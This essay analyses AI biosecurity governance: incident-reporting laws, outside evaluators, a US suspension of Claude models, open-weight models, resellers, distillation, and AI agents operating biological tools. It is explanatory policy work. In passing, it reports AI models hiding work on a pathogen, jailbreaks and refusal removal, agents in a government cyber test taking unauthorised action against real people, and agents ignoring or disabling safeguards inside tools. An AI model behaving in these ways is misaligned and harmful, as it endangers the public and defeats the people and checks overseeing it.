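The hypothesis needs qualifying because state legislators did require developers to report deceptive models before anyone was hurt, though they did not extend that requirement to dangerous users. A developer might therefore have to report a model that hid its work on a pathogen, but not a person who openly asked for the same work and received it.

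Requiring companies to report only incidents that cause harm spares officials thousands of false alarms, and companies can usually identify an injury more easily than a virologist's bad intentions. But this rule suits biology badly, because an infectious agent may already be spreading when the first injury makes the incident reportable. By then, the authorities have lost their best chance to prevent an outbreak.

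The rule also fits awkwardly with the stated aims of California's legislators. They wrote in their findings that incident reports should help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". If a model gave an untrained person accurate instructions for a weapon, that would be early evidence of such a capability.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an incident had emerged by July 2025. Its own definition covers any event that caused harm or could have. Under that definition, the ChatGPT answers would probably count as an incident. The five Anthropic cases would be more debatable, because someone would have to judge how likely each project was to lead to harm.

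### Other duties that might cover misuse

The EU's Code comes closest to covering these cases. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company doesn't have to report a near miss separately, but it must update its Model Report if the near miss gives it reasonable grounds to think that its argument for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. It must then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of the update's approval.

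The ChatGPT user who received poison instructions and talked about killing their parents would be a plausible near miss. OpenAI could respond that one possible poisoning doesn't undermine its case on systemic risk, which concerns large-scale harm. That argument would be weaker if its staff had found that ChatGPT gave many accurate answers to questions about biological weapons, because this would suggest that its safeguards worked less well than it had assumed.

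Anthropic's cases are less clearly near misses, since the company didn't claim that any project was close to causing harm. But they might still be relevant to its Model Reports. A company that relied on regional restrictions to keep certain users out would need to reconsider that argument after finding that those users routinely got in. If Anthropic had already assumed that they would get in, it could reasonably leave its conclusion unchanged.

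Even without a near miss, companies must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. These updates could give the AI Office a better picture of misuse than any of the state laws would. However, the AI Office is not a police force, and Model Reports assess models rather than users. OpenAI could, for example, revise its estimate of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers without identifying the user who asked for one.

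California's law could require some disclosure indirectly. A large developer must follow its own published framework, so a promise there to refer dangerous users to the police would become enforceable, though the company can avoid this by leaving the promise out. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could stop a company from denying misuse it knew about, but doesn't generally require the company to disclose it.

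California law sometimes lets employees disclose more than their company has to. It protects staff responsible for critical safety risks who report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report before anyone is hurt. This part of the law also covers general-purpose models below the computing threshold, so it could apply to a weaker model such as Haiku. Some of the people who spoke to the Journal about ChatGPT might have qualified, if they were responsible for critical safety risks and the danger they saw was large enough.

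New York has the most room to change its rules without a new statute. Its new office may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency and fit the purpose of the RAISE Act. The Act's examples include follow-up information after a critical safety incident but not reports of misuse, though the list is not exhaustive. A developer would probably challenge a broad duty to report users as going beyond what the legislature intended. A requirement to provide anonymous yearly figures on serious biological misuse would be easier to defend. California's regular review is less promising because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of an incident.

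### Filings and enforcement so far

Outsiders have little way of knowing what companies have filed. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. California officials may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they don't have to tell the public that it exists. As with system cards, the secrecy helps keep useful details from attackers.

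California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's trade secrets. Because the summary will count only critical safety incidents, the total could be zero even if hundreds of people had received dangerous biological answers.

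Enforcement would be easier to see, because California's attorney general must go to court to obtain a penalty, but someone must first discover the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. This is a fair criticism of the duty to report incidents in particular, because an unreported incident may be known only to the company's staff, while anyone can notice that a company hasn't published a framework.

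On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to demand information from a company. That was eight days after the Journal published its investigation and more than a month before Anthropic published its five cases. The Commission could use those powers to ask either company whether it had treated its cases as near misses and why it had or had not updated its Model Reports.

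## Who outside the companies checks the safeguards?

The European Union's AI Office is the only outside body with a statutory power to examine a frontier model without the developer's consent. A US government centre, a British government institute and private evaluators such as SecureBio do most of the known outside testing in biology, but they all depend on developers to give them access.

### The American centre

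The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons as the centre's main concerns when it tests models for national security risks.

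The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, followed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let government staff test models before and after release. ExecutiveGov reported that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

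Taxpayers fund the centre, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. But it also serves as the industry's main contact in government, and its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Those duties could make it reluctant to publish findings that would embarrass an American company.

The public sees little of the testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. The recent assessments that NIST advertises include those of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For American models, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developer chooses to put in a system card.

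The centre cannot stop a release, and Congress has not established it by statute, although a draft House bill would. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might get test results to decision-makers faster, but it would also bring the people responsible for the tests closer to the president's political staff.

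### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models for chemical and biological misuse, among other dangers. Like its American counterpart, it works with companies by agreement and has no power to block a model.

OpenAI gave the institute unusually broad access in 2025. From May to August, they worked together on preventing biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI supplied models without guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the models it uses for safety monitoring. Anthropic said it had given British and American government researchers its Claude models at several stages of development and its classifier system.

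The policy guidance may have been as useful to testers as the unguarded models, because a tester who knows what OpenAI meant to allow can tell whether a safeguard failed or was deliberately loose. Readers of SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol could not tell which was the case.

AISI publishes much more about hacking than about biology. In 2026 its posts on named frontier models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, covered their cyber abilities or behaviour. AISI published two pieces on biology on 26 October. One tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological tools from limited information, and the other examined a safeguard for open-weight protein models. Neither title names a general-purpose model from a frontier developer.

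In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested both models before release and included biological tests.

The British government is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will be an independent non-profit, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, and its first projects are early detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Those projects don't include checking AI companies' safeguards, but Hindustan Times reports that the lab is also meant to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million. If the lab does start to judge safeguards, it will be judging those of two of its largest backers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised up to £200 million between them, largely in computing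 power, model credits and access to their models.

### SecureBio and other private evaluators

A private evaluator works on whatever terms it can agree with the developer. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model with the surrounding filters switched off, including one without trained refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods and published a full report as well as a summary.

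Because SecureBio was free to publish, the public can read a finding that bears on the dispute over skilled users. SecureBio's specialists concluded that the version without refusals gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement. This was the opinion of SecureBio's staff rather than the result of a controlled trial, but it came from outside the company.

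SecureBio does not say in its summary who paid for the work. It thanks OpenAI's Preparedness team for the opportunity and says it looks forward to more engagement with developers. An evaluator that depends on invitations from a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whether or not the company pays a fee.

The developer also decides what outsiders test and when. SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after the limited release, so the result could not affect the decision to begin that release. Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risk, and no rule required it to disclose one.

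### The EU AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can examine a company's model without being invited. It can demand documents from the company. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.

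Companies send the office a Model Report, which it can act on, but they do not need its approval before they release a model. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must also normally bring in qualified independent evaluators. The Code makes exceptions for a model that is as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

The EU funds its AI Office, and confidentiality rules limit what the office may publish about a company's secrets. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, says it is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act can close the gap between what models can do and how well safeguards contain them.

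| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AISI | SecureBio | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Agreement with the developer | AI Act |
| Access relevant to biology | Models with safeguards reduced or removed | From OpenAI in 2025: unguarded models, safeguard prototypes, internal guidance | For GPT-5.6 Sol: several versions, filters off, one without refusals | Model Reports; can demand documents and technical access |
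| Timing | Before and after release | About four months with OpenAI in 2025 | Abilities before the limited release, safeguards after it | Any time; the Commission sets the deadline |
| Who pays | US government | UK government | Not stated in its summary | EU |
| What the public sees | Little about American models | General research; model reports mostly on hacking | Summary and full report | Depends on confidentiality rules |
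| Can it stop a release? | No | No | No | No advance veto, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### The June executive order covers hacking

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), does not mention biology. It directs agencies to build a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify.

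A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or approval. The administration finished the framework at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise describes the framework as a test of hacking ability.

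The reviews could still cover biology, because they may build on the Commerce Department centre's existing evaluations, which include biosecurity (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But the centre was already doing this work under its own agreements, and a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review under the order.

A thirty-day review period would also be short for biology. It is long enough for question sets and expert red-teaming, but not for repeating the 2025 randomised laboratory trial of novices, which ran from June to August. The Congressional Research Service warns more generally that reviews under the order could miss risks if the period is too short, the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to take part.

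In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its remit includes biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, his administration directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone.

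The directive relied on export control law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, issued it, according to Cyber Security News (2026). US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the country as an export, which explains the directive's reach. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The executive order did not prevent it, because the order left agencies' existing powers intact.

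Nothing public suggests that biology was a reason for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration that used the method to find a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them too. Cyber Security News reported that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised the concerns about possible ways around the safeguards.

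The government's next steps also suggest that its concern was hacking. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model still needed an export licence, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The original letter explained so little that an unstated biological concern remains possible, but there is no evidence of one.

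Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that no company could release a new model under the standard it thought the government was applying. The biology results give this argument some support. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about a third of SecureBio's high-risk prompts even though no special method was used. That would be a stronger reason to withdraw a model than the demonstration Anthropic described.

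The episode shows that the US government can stop a frontier model within hours, even though its testing centre can't. But an export control restricts who receives a technology, and a biological attack could as easily come from an American citizen. The government also published no standard with the control that other companies could use to judge whether their own models risked suspension.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

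An audit examines a company's practices, so it can cover things a model test misses, such as whether staff followed the company's rules. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Developers will pay proportional fees toward the cost of administering the law, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

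How much anyone can learn about biological safeguards from an Illinois audit will depend partly on the company's own framework. An auditor can check whether a company kept a specific promise, such as testing its classifiers against biological misuse every month, but has little to check if the promise is vague. An auditor without biological expertise could confirm that a company had followed its procedure without being able to judge whether the procedure was any good.

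Congress might replace part of this system before it begins. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which two House members released in June 2026, would require large developers to get audits from designated "independent verification organizations". It would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The sponsors had not formally introduced the draft when Mintz described it in July.

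California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given developers some protection from lawsuits over certified products. That protection would have rewarded developers for submitting to checks, but an approved body might have attracted more customers by being lenient. AB 1405, another California bill, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. Neither bill had created a duty to audit frontier models by July 2026, when Mintz still counted Illinois as the first state with one.

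The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to let independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That test is poorly suited to biological misuse, because Claude's safeguards worked largely as designed when they let the venom and toxin projects through.

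In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, instead of receiving a model shortly before launch. The evaluator could therefore see how a safeguard changed after release, or why executives lowered a risk rating, as OpenAI's reportedly did for GPT-5.

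The arrangement would be worth much less if the company could choose the evaluators, limit them to cybersecurity or approve what they published. Outsiders who spend a long time inside a company can also become sympathetic to it. The two executives' pledges are voluntary, and neither is evidence that anyone has begun checking the safeguards against biological misuse.

### Objections to the checks, and the companies' replies

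Raj Panjabi thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), he calls for clear triggers that would make governments act before a crisis. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its statement on the Fable 5 directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The United States does not yet have such a process.

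When a developer pays its evaluator, it creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing, where the company under examination usually hires the auditor. The developer can choose a lenient evaluator without asking for a favourable result. SecureBio tries to address this by keeping control of its methods and publishing them, so readers can look for signs of pressure. It would be a stronger safeguard if a public body collected the money and chose the evaluator. Illinois will collect fees from developers, but it will use them to administer its law.

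Government institutes avoid this conflict but have trouble matching the companies' expertise. Properly assessing Anthropic's chikungunya case would require enough biology to understand the grant application and a security clearance to check the institute involved against intelligence files. Few people are likely to have both, and Britain's new biosecurity lab will be recruiting from much the same group. Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up NIST's capacity to test models for national security risks, has since moved to RAND, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). One departure doesn't prove a shortage, but a small team can lose a lot of knowledge when one person leaves.

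Companies and evaluators keep test questions secret partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because a test stops working once models have seen the questions. The American centre's first benchmark with Scale AI, published in October 2026, consists of 600 questions on dual-use chemistry. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that the questions had to stay private so that people could trust the scores. Scale AI still published overall results for about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use. Government institutes could publish overall results for biology too, or at least state how long they had a model, which versions they received and whether they agreed with the developer's conclusion.

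Giving more outsiders access also carries a risk. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests, and it has since tightened the security of its testing systems. If someone stole a biology model that had no safeguards from an evaluator, the consequences could be worse. Companies therefore have reason to insist on strict security and a short list of testers, but not to refuse independent testing.

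Even thorough testing of this kind would not have uncovered the events of 2026. The institutes and SecureBio examine models and safeguards, and the published accounts of their access do not mention customers' conversations or decisions to ban users. An evaluator could have found that ChatGPT gave accurate answers about poisons without learning that hundreds of people had asked, or that OpenAI had reported none of them. The AI Office could demand such records if it had reason to look. An embedded evaluator might find them, but only if the company's agreement covered the teams that investigate users.

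## Which models and users escape these arrangements?

The safeguards, tests and laws described so far mostly depend on a developer running its own model and seeing who uses it. When people download a model, the developer no longer controls how it runs or sees who uses it. A developer may also be unable to monitor users who go through a reseller, or whose contracts stop it from keeping their conversations. Another company can train a model to imitate a protected one, and many specialised biology tools come from developers that the frontier rules don't cover.

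### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and change it. The developer can't see what these users ask the model, and it can't ban them. If the developer later learns that the model is dangerous in biology, it can take down its own files but can't delete the copies other people have made.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch measures this with an index of general capability, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month lag may not hold for biology, because the lag varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for hacking.

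The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By December 2025, OpenAI had been treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology for five months. If GLM-5.2 is as good at biology as it is overall, anyone can now download a model at roughly the level for which OpenAI requires strong safeguards.

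GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but far more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. Publicly known jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. But a user who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as an attacker could, instead of using Z.ai's service.

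### What their developers publish about biology

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. The company and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were among the Seoul signatories that had published no safety framework by late 2025.

Most of the detailed public evidence about Chinese models therefore comes from foreign governments, and much of it concerns hacking. A commentary in Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and calls the models' safeguards "consistently weak". It also argues that the United States should hold back China's AI developers, but its example involves hacking and online scams, not biology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also focuses on hacking. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, which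 left up to eleven days to test the public model while Moonshot could still withhold its weights.

France's Mistral AI, the best-known European developer of open-weight models, was in the same position. It had therefore not said, in the document meant for that purpose, which biological capabilities would lead it to withhold a model.

American developers have published more. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the open-weight model Beam's effect on biological weapons as "Limited" compared with other open models. Unlike OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 tools, this one rises with each release, so many "Limited" effects could add up to a large one.

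Reflection also reports that Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over all categories of harm. Beam scored much lower on SecureBio's high-risk biology prompts. Reflection's list of outside tests has separate entries for hacking and for attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, but not for biology. The general red-teaming may have covered biology.

A refusal rate describes the model as the developer released it, so a better test for an open-weight model is to retrain it to be as harmful as possible and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and reported that the retrained model stayed below the company's High threshold in biology. The result supported that release, but gives little assurance about the more capable open-weight models of 2026.

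### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer could try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach by filtering such material out of the training data, then asking the models questions on related topics as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The models did no better than chance when they had to complete a statement without seeing a list of options, and their general knowledge barely declined.

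The researchers compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing when it moves towards harmful content. Circuit-breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Filtering did slightly better on completion questions and, on average, held up better against one type of automated attack. Filtering is attractive for open-weight models mainly because removing a model's refusals achieves less when the model doesn't have the knowledge.

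But an attacker could give a filtered model the missing papers, let it search the internet, or train it on the removed material. A model that reasons well might also work out some of what it was never taught. Filtering protects better against novices than against experts, who can supply the knowledge themselves and may mainly want help with analysis and planning. It also makes the model less useful for vaccine work, which draws on the same virology.

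Some developers already filter their data. According to its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous topics that went into the design of several frontier models, though the review doesn't name the models in its account of this work. The method is still unfinished, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists shared filters among the field's priorities, along with ways to durably remove dangerous knowledge from open models and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in.

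### Why the legal thresholds miss many open models

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ computing operations, GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10²⁴ and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. All three are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Newer models may exceed the EU's threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. But these estimates show that a developer can come within months of the frontier without using the amount of computing that the laws treat as a sign of danger.

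Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million was also well below the $500 million that triggers the state laws' heavier duties, although by July 2026 investors valued the company at about $65 billion. Alibaba is far larger, so its revenue wouldn't exempt it, but its open-weight models could still fall below the computing threshold. Some American models may fall below it too. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels that figure speculative.

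Even a developer that meets both tests can report only what it finds out. If someone used a downloaded model to make a weapon, the developer would probably learn of it from the police or the press. A regulator could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but existing copies would remain.

### Resellers

A reseller opens accounts with a developer and sells access to other people. The developer sees the reseller's name, payment details and location, but not those of the person using the model. This defeats much of the developer's account monitoring, which relies on patterns in one person's behaviour. If a dozen strangers share an account, a virologist's questions are mixed with requests for marketing copy and code. Several researchers may also spread one project over many accounts. A ban cuts off all of an account's users at once, but they can move to the reseller's next account.

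Some of the scientists in Anthropic's September cases reached Claude through resold access. Anthropic describes resale as a large trade, in which services create thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. Some of the traffic therefore appears to come from legitimate businesses whose keys were stolen. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while those customers thought they were using Kimi. A person could therefore get an answer from Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic would have no direct way to identify that person.

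Resale also harms users' privacy. Anthropic says that many resellers save conversations without their customers' knowledge, and that some sell them to AI companies as training data. A scientist who uses a reseller to avoid Anthropic's scrutiny may be giving unpublished research to someone who protects it less carefully.

Anthropic's main response to suspected resale or use from an unsupported country is to demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. This should make resale more expensive, though a reseller that already uses stolen identities may pass some checks.

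### Conversations the developer doesn't keep

Zero data retention prevents later review, because the developer has agreed to discard conversations once its automated systems have checked them. Investigators who learn of a new danger can't search these conversations for it, and a review like Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity can't include them.

Customers have good reasons to want these contracts. A hospital may send a model patient records, a law firm confidential advice, and a drug company the structure of a compound it hasn't patented. Stored copies can leak, a dishonest employee can obtain them, and a court can order a company to produce records only if it kept them. European data protection law also tells companies not to keep personal data longer than they need it. Researchers who test AI models also use services without retention, so that their private questions don't leak into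 training data.

These reasons are often strongest in biology, where research is commercially valuable and may involve patients. A ban on zero retention would therefore expose many legitimate laboratories to watch a few suspicious ones. A more proportionate rule would require some retention only for customers who want access to the most dangerous biological capabilities, and would limit who can read the records. Anthropic argues for something close to this, saying that safe access in this field depends on evidence about the user's account and institution and on enough stored data to identify misuse. Anthropic also benefits from a policy that gives it more information about its customers, so rules on what else it may do with the records would matter.

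Anthropic gave no figure for the share of biology conversations that pass through resellers or the share that it doesn't keep, so nobody outside the companies can say how large either gap is.

The laws on large developers apply to Anthropic and OpenAI no matter how people access their models. But the state laws do not require a company to keep users' conversations, and a company cannot report an incident it never discovers. A reseller that trains no models has no duties as a frontier developer, even though it may be the only business that knows who its customers are.

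### Copied models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies commonly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, in which another company secretly collects answers on a large scale, usually through fraudulent accounts. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed such campaigns to seven companies based in China.

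| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given; bought transcripts from data sellers |
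| MiniMax | Not given | Not given; ran a resale service through a shell company |

According to Anthropic, the companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and long tasks. Anthropic doesn't accuse any of them of trying to extract biological knowledge. Its concern about biology comes from its own research, which it says shows that training a model on a frontier model's answers can help that model gain dangerous biological capabilities, even when the answers contain little biology. This is plausible, since better reasoning helps with almost any technical problem. But Anthropic published no figures or method with the claim, so outsiders can't tell how much biological ability a model trained this way gains.

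Anthropic also says that its safeguards "do not transfer" to the copy. This is true of its classifiers, monitoring and bans, which work outside the model. But refusals could transfer if a company included Claude's refusals in its training data, although a company that wanted the most useful model would probably leave them out. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, so a model from an accused company can still have some safeguards.

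Restrictions on the original model seem to limit what others can copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect hacking answers from Claude Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival's model. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5, which the public can't use. If the same is true in biology, strict classifiers and trusted access protect against copying as well as direct misuse.

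### How China and the companies responded

Anthropic had accused Alibaba once before, in a June letter to two US senators. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). In the article, Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry, called distillation a widely used technique. He said the allegations reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance and were an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

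On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, US agencies including the FBI and the NSA accused six Chinese companies of systematically copying American models, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). All of them except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's report. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry said distillation was a neutral method that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

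Distillation is common, as both the ministry and Anthropic say. The dispute is about how the companies obtained the answers, and neither Tian nor the ministry is reported to have addressed the details about fraudulent accounts. The American agencies' accusation gives Anthropic's account some support. But Anthropic is accusing competitors that it wants Congress to penalise, and only Anthropic holds the records on which it bases the accusation. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* points out that Anthropic is also defending itself against music publishers who say it copied song lyrics to train Claude.

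The state laws' incident definitions do not cover distillation, even if it leads to harm. They cover injury caused by someone who takes a model's weights without permission, but a company that distils a model trains its own model on the original's answers without taking the weights. Distillation also lets a company build a capable model with less computing power, which makes it easier to stay below the computing thresholds.

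### Biological design tools and the agents that run them

Specialised biological tools do things that a chatbot can't do well alone, such as predicting the effect of a genetic change or designing a protein. They used to be hard to operate because a user had to know which tool suited the task, prepare the data, write code to connect one program to another, and interpret technical output. An AI agent can now do much of that work.

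Combining AI agents with biological tools may therefore be more dangerous than either alone, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers. The combination could let less skilled people use existing tools and help experts design and improve biological agents in ways that would otherwise be impractical. The Forum cites RAND research from June 2026 in which AI agents could already begin to choose and operate several biological tools. It expects them to coordinate much longer projects soon, perhaps including experiments in automated laboratories that accept orders online.

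Restricting the tools may not be enough. Some tool developers limit who can use their software or leave data on dangerous viruses out of its training. The Forum warns that an agent might rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or help a user restore what the developer left out. ChatGPT agent did something similar, though crudely, when it wrote a substitute design tool in 2025, and later agents are better programmers. The Forum also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside a tool.

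The Forum recommends that frontier developers test their models together with biological tools, not just separately. It also recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots, because each step in a project may look harmless while the order of the steps, the code the agent runs and the data it opens reveal the purpose. For the riskiest work, the Forum suggests extra authorisation, stored logs and human review. These measures are sensible, but the Forum's members could apply them only to their own models. The brief acknowledges that frontier developers can't monitor biological tools in general.

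The size of this gap is the hardest to judge. The Frontier Model Forum calls its concerns preliminary and bases them largely on conversations with experts, including some from its member companies. It does not estimate how much an agent with these tools adds to what a person could already do. It also notes that the tools vary widely in risk, and that many only analyse data or check data quality.

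State laws on large developers cover only part of the combination of a general-purpose model and a biological tool. A company such as OpenAI must assess its model's catastrophic risks, which could include the model operating such a tool. The laws don't cover the tool, however powerful, because they apply to general-purpose models. The tool's developer may be a university laboratory that earns no revenue from it.

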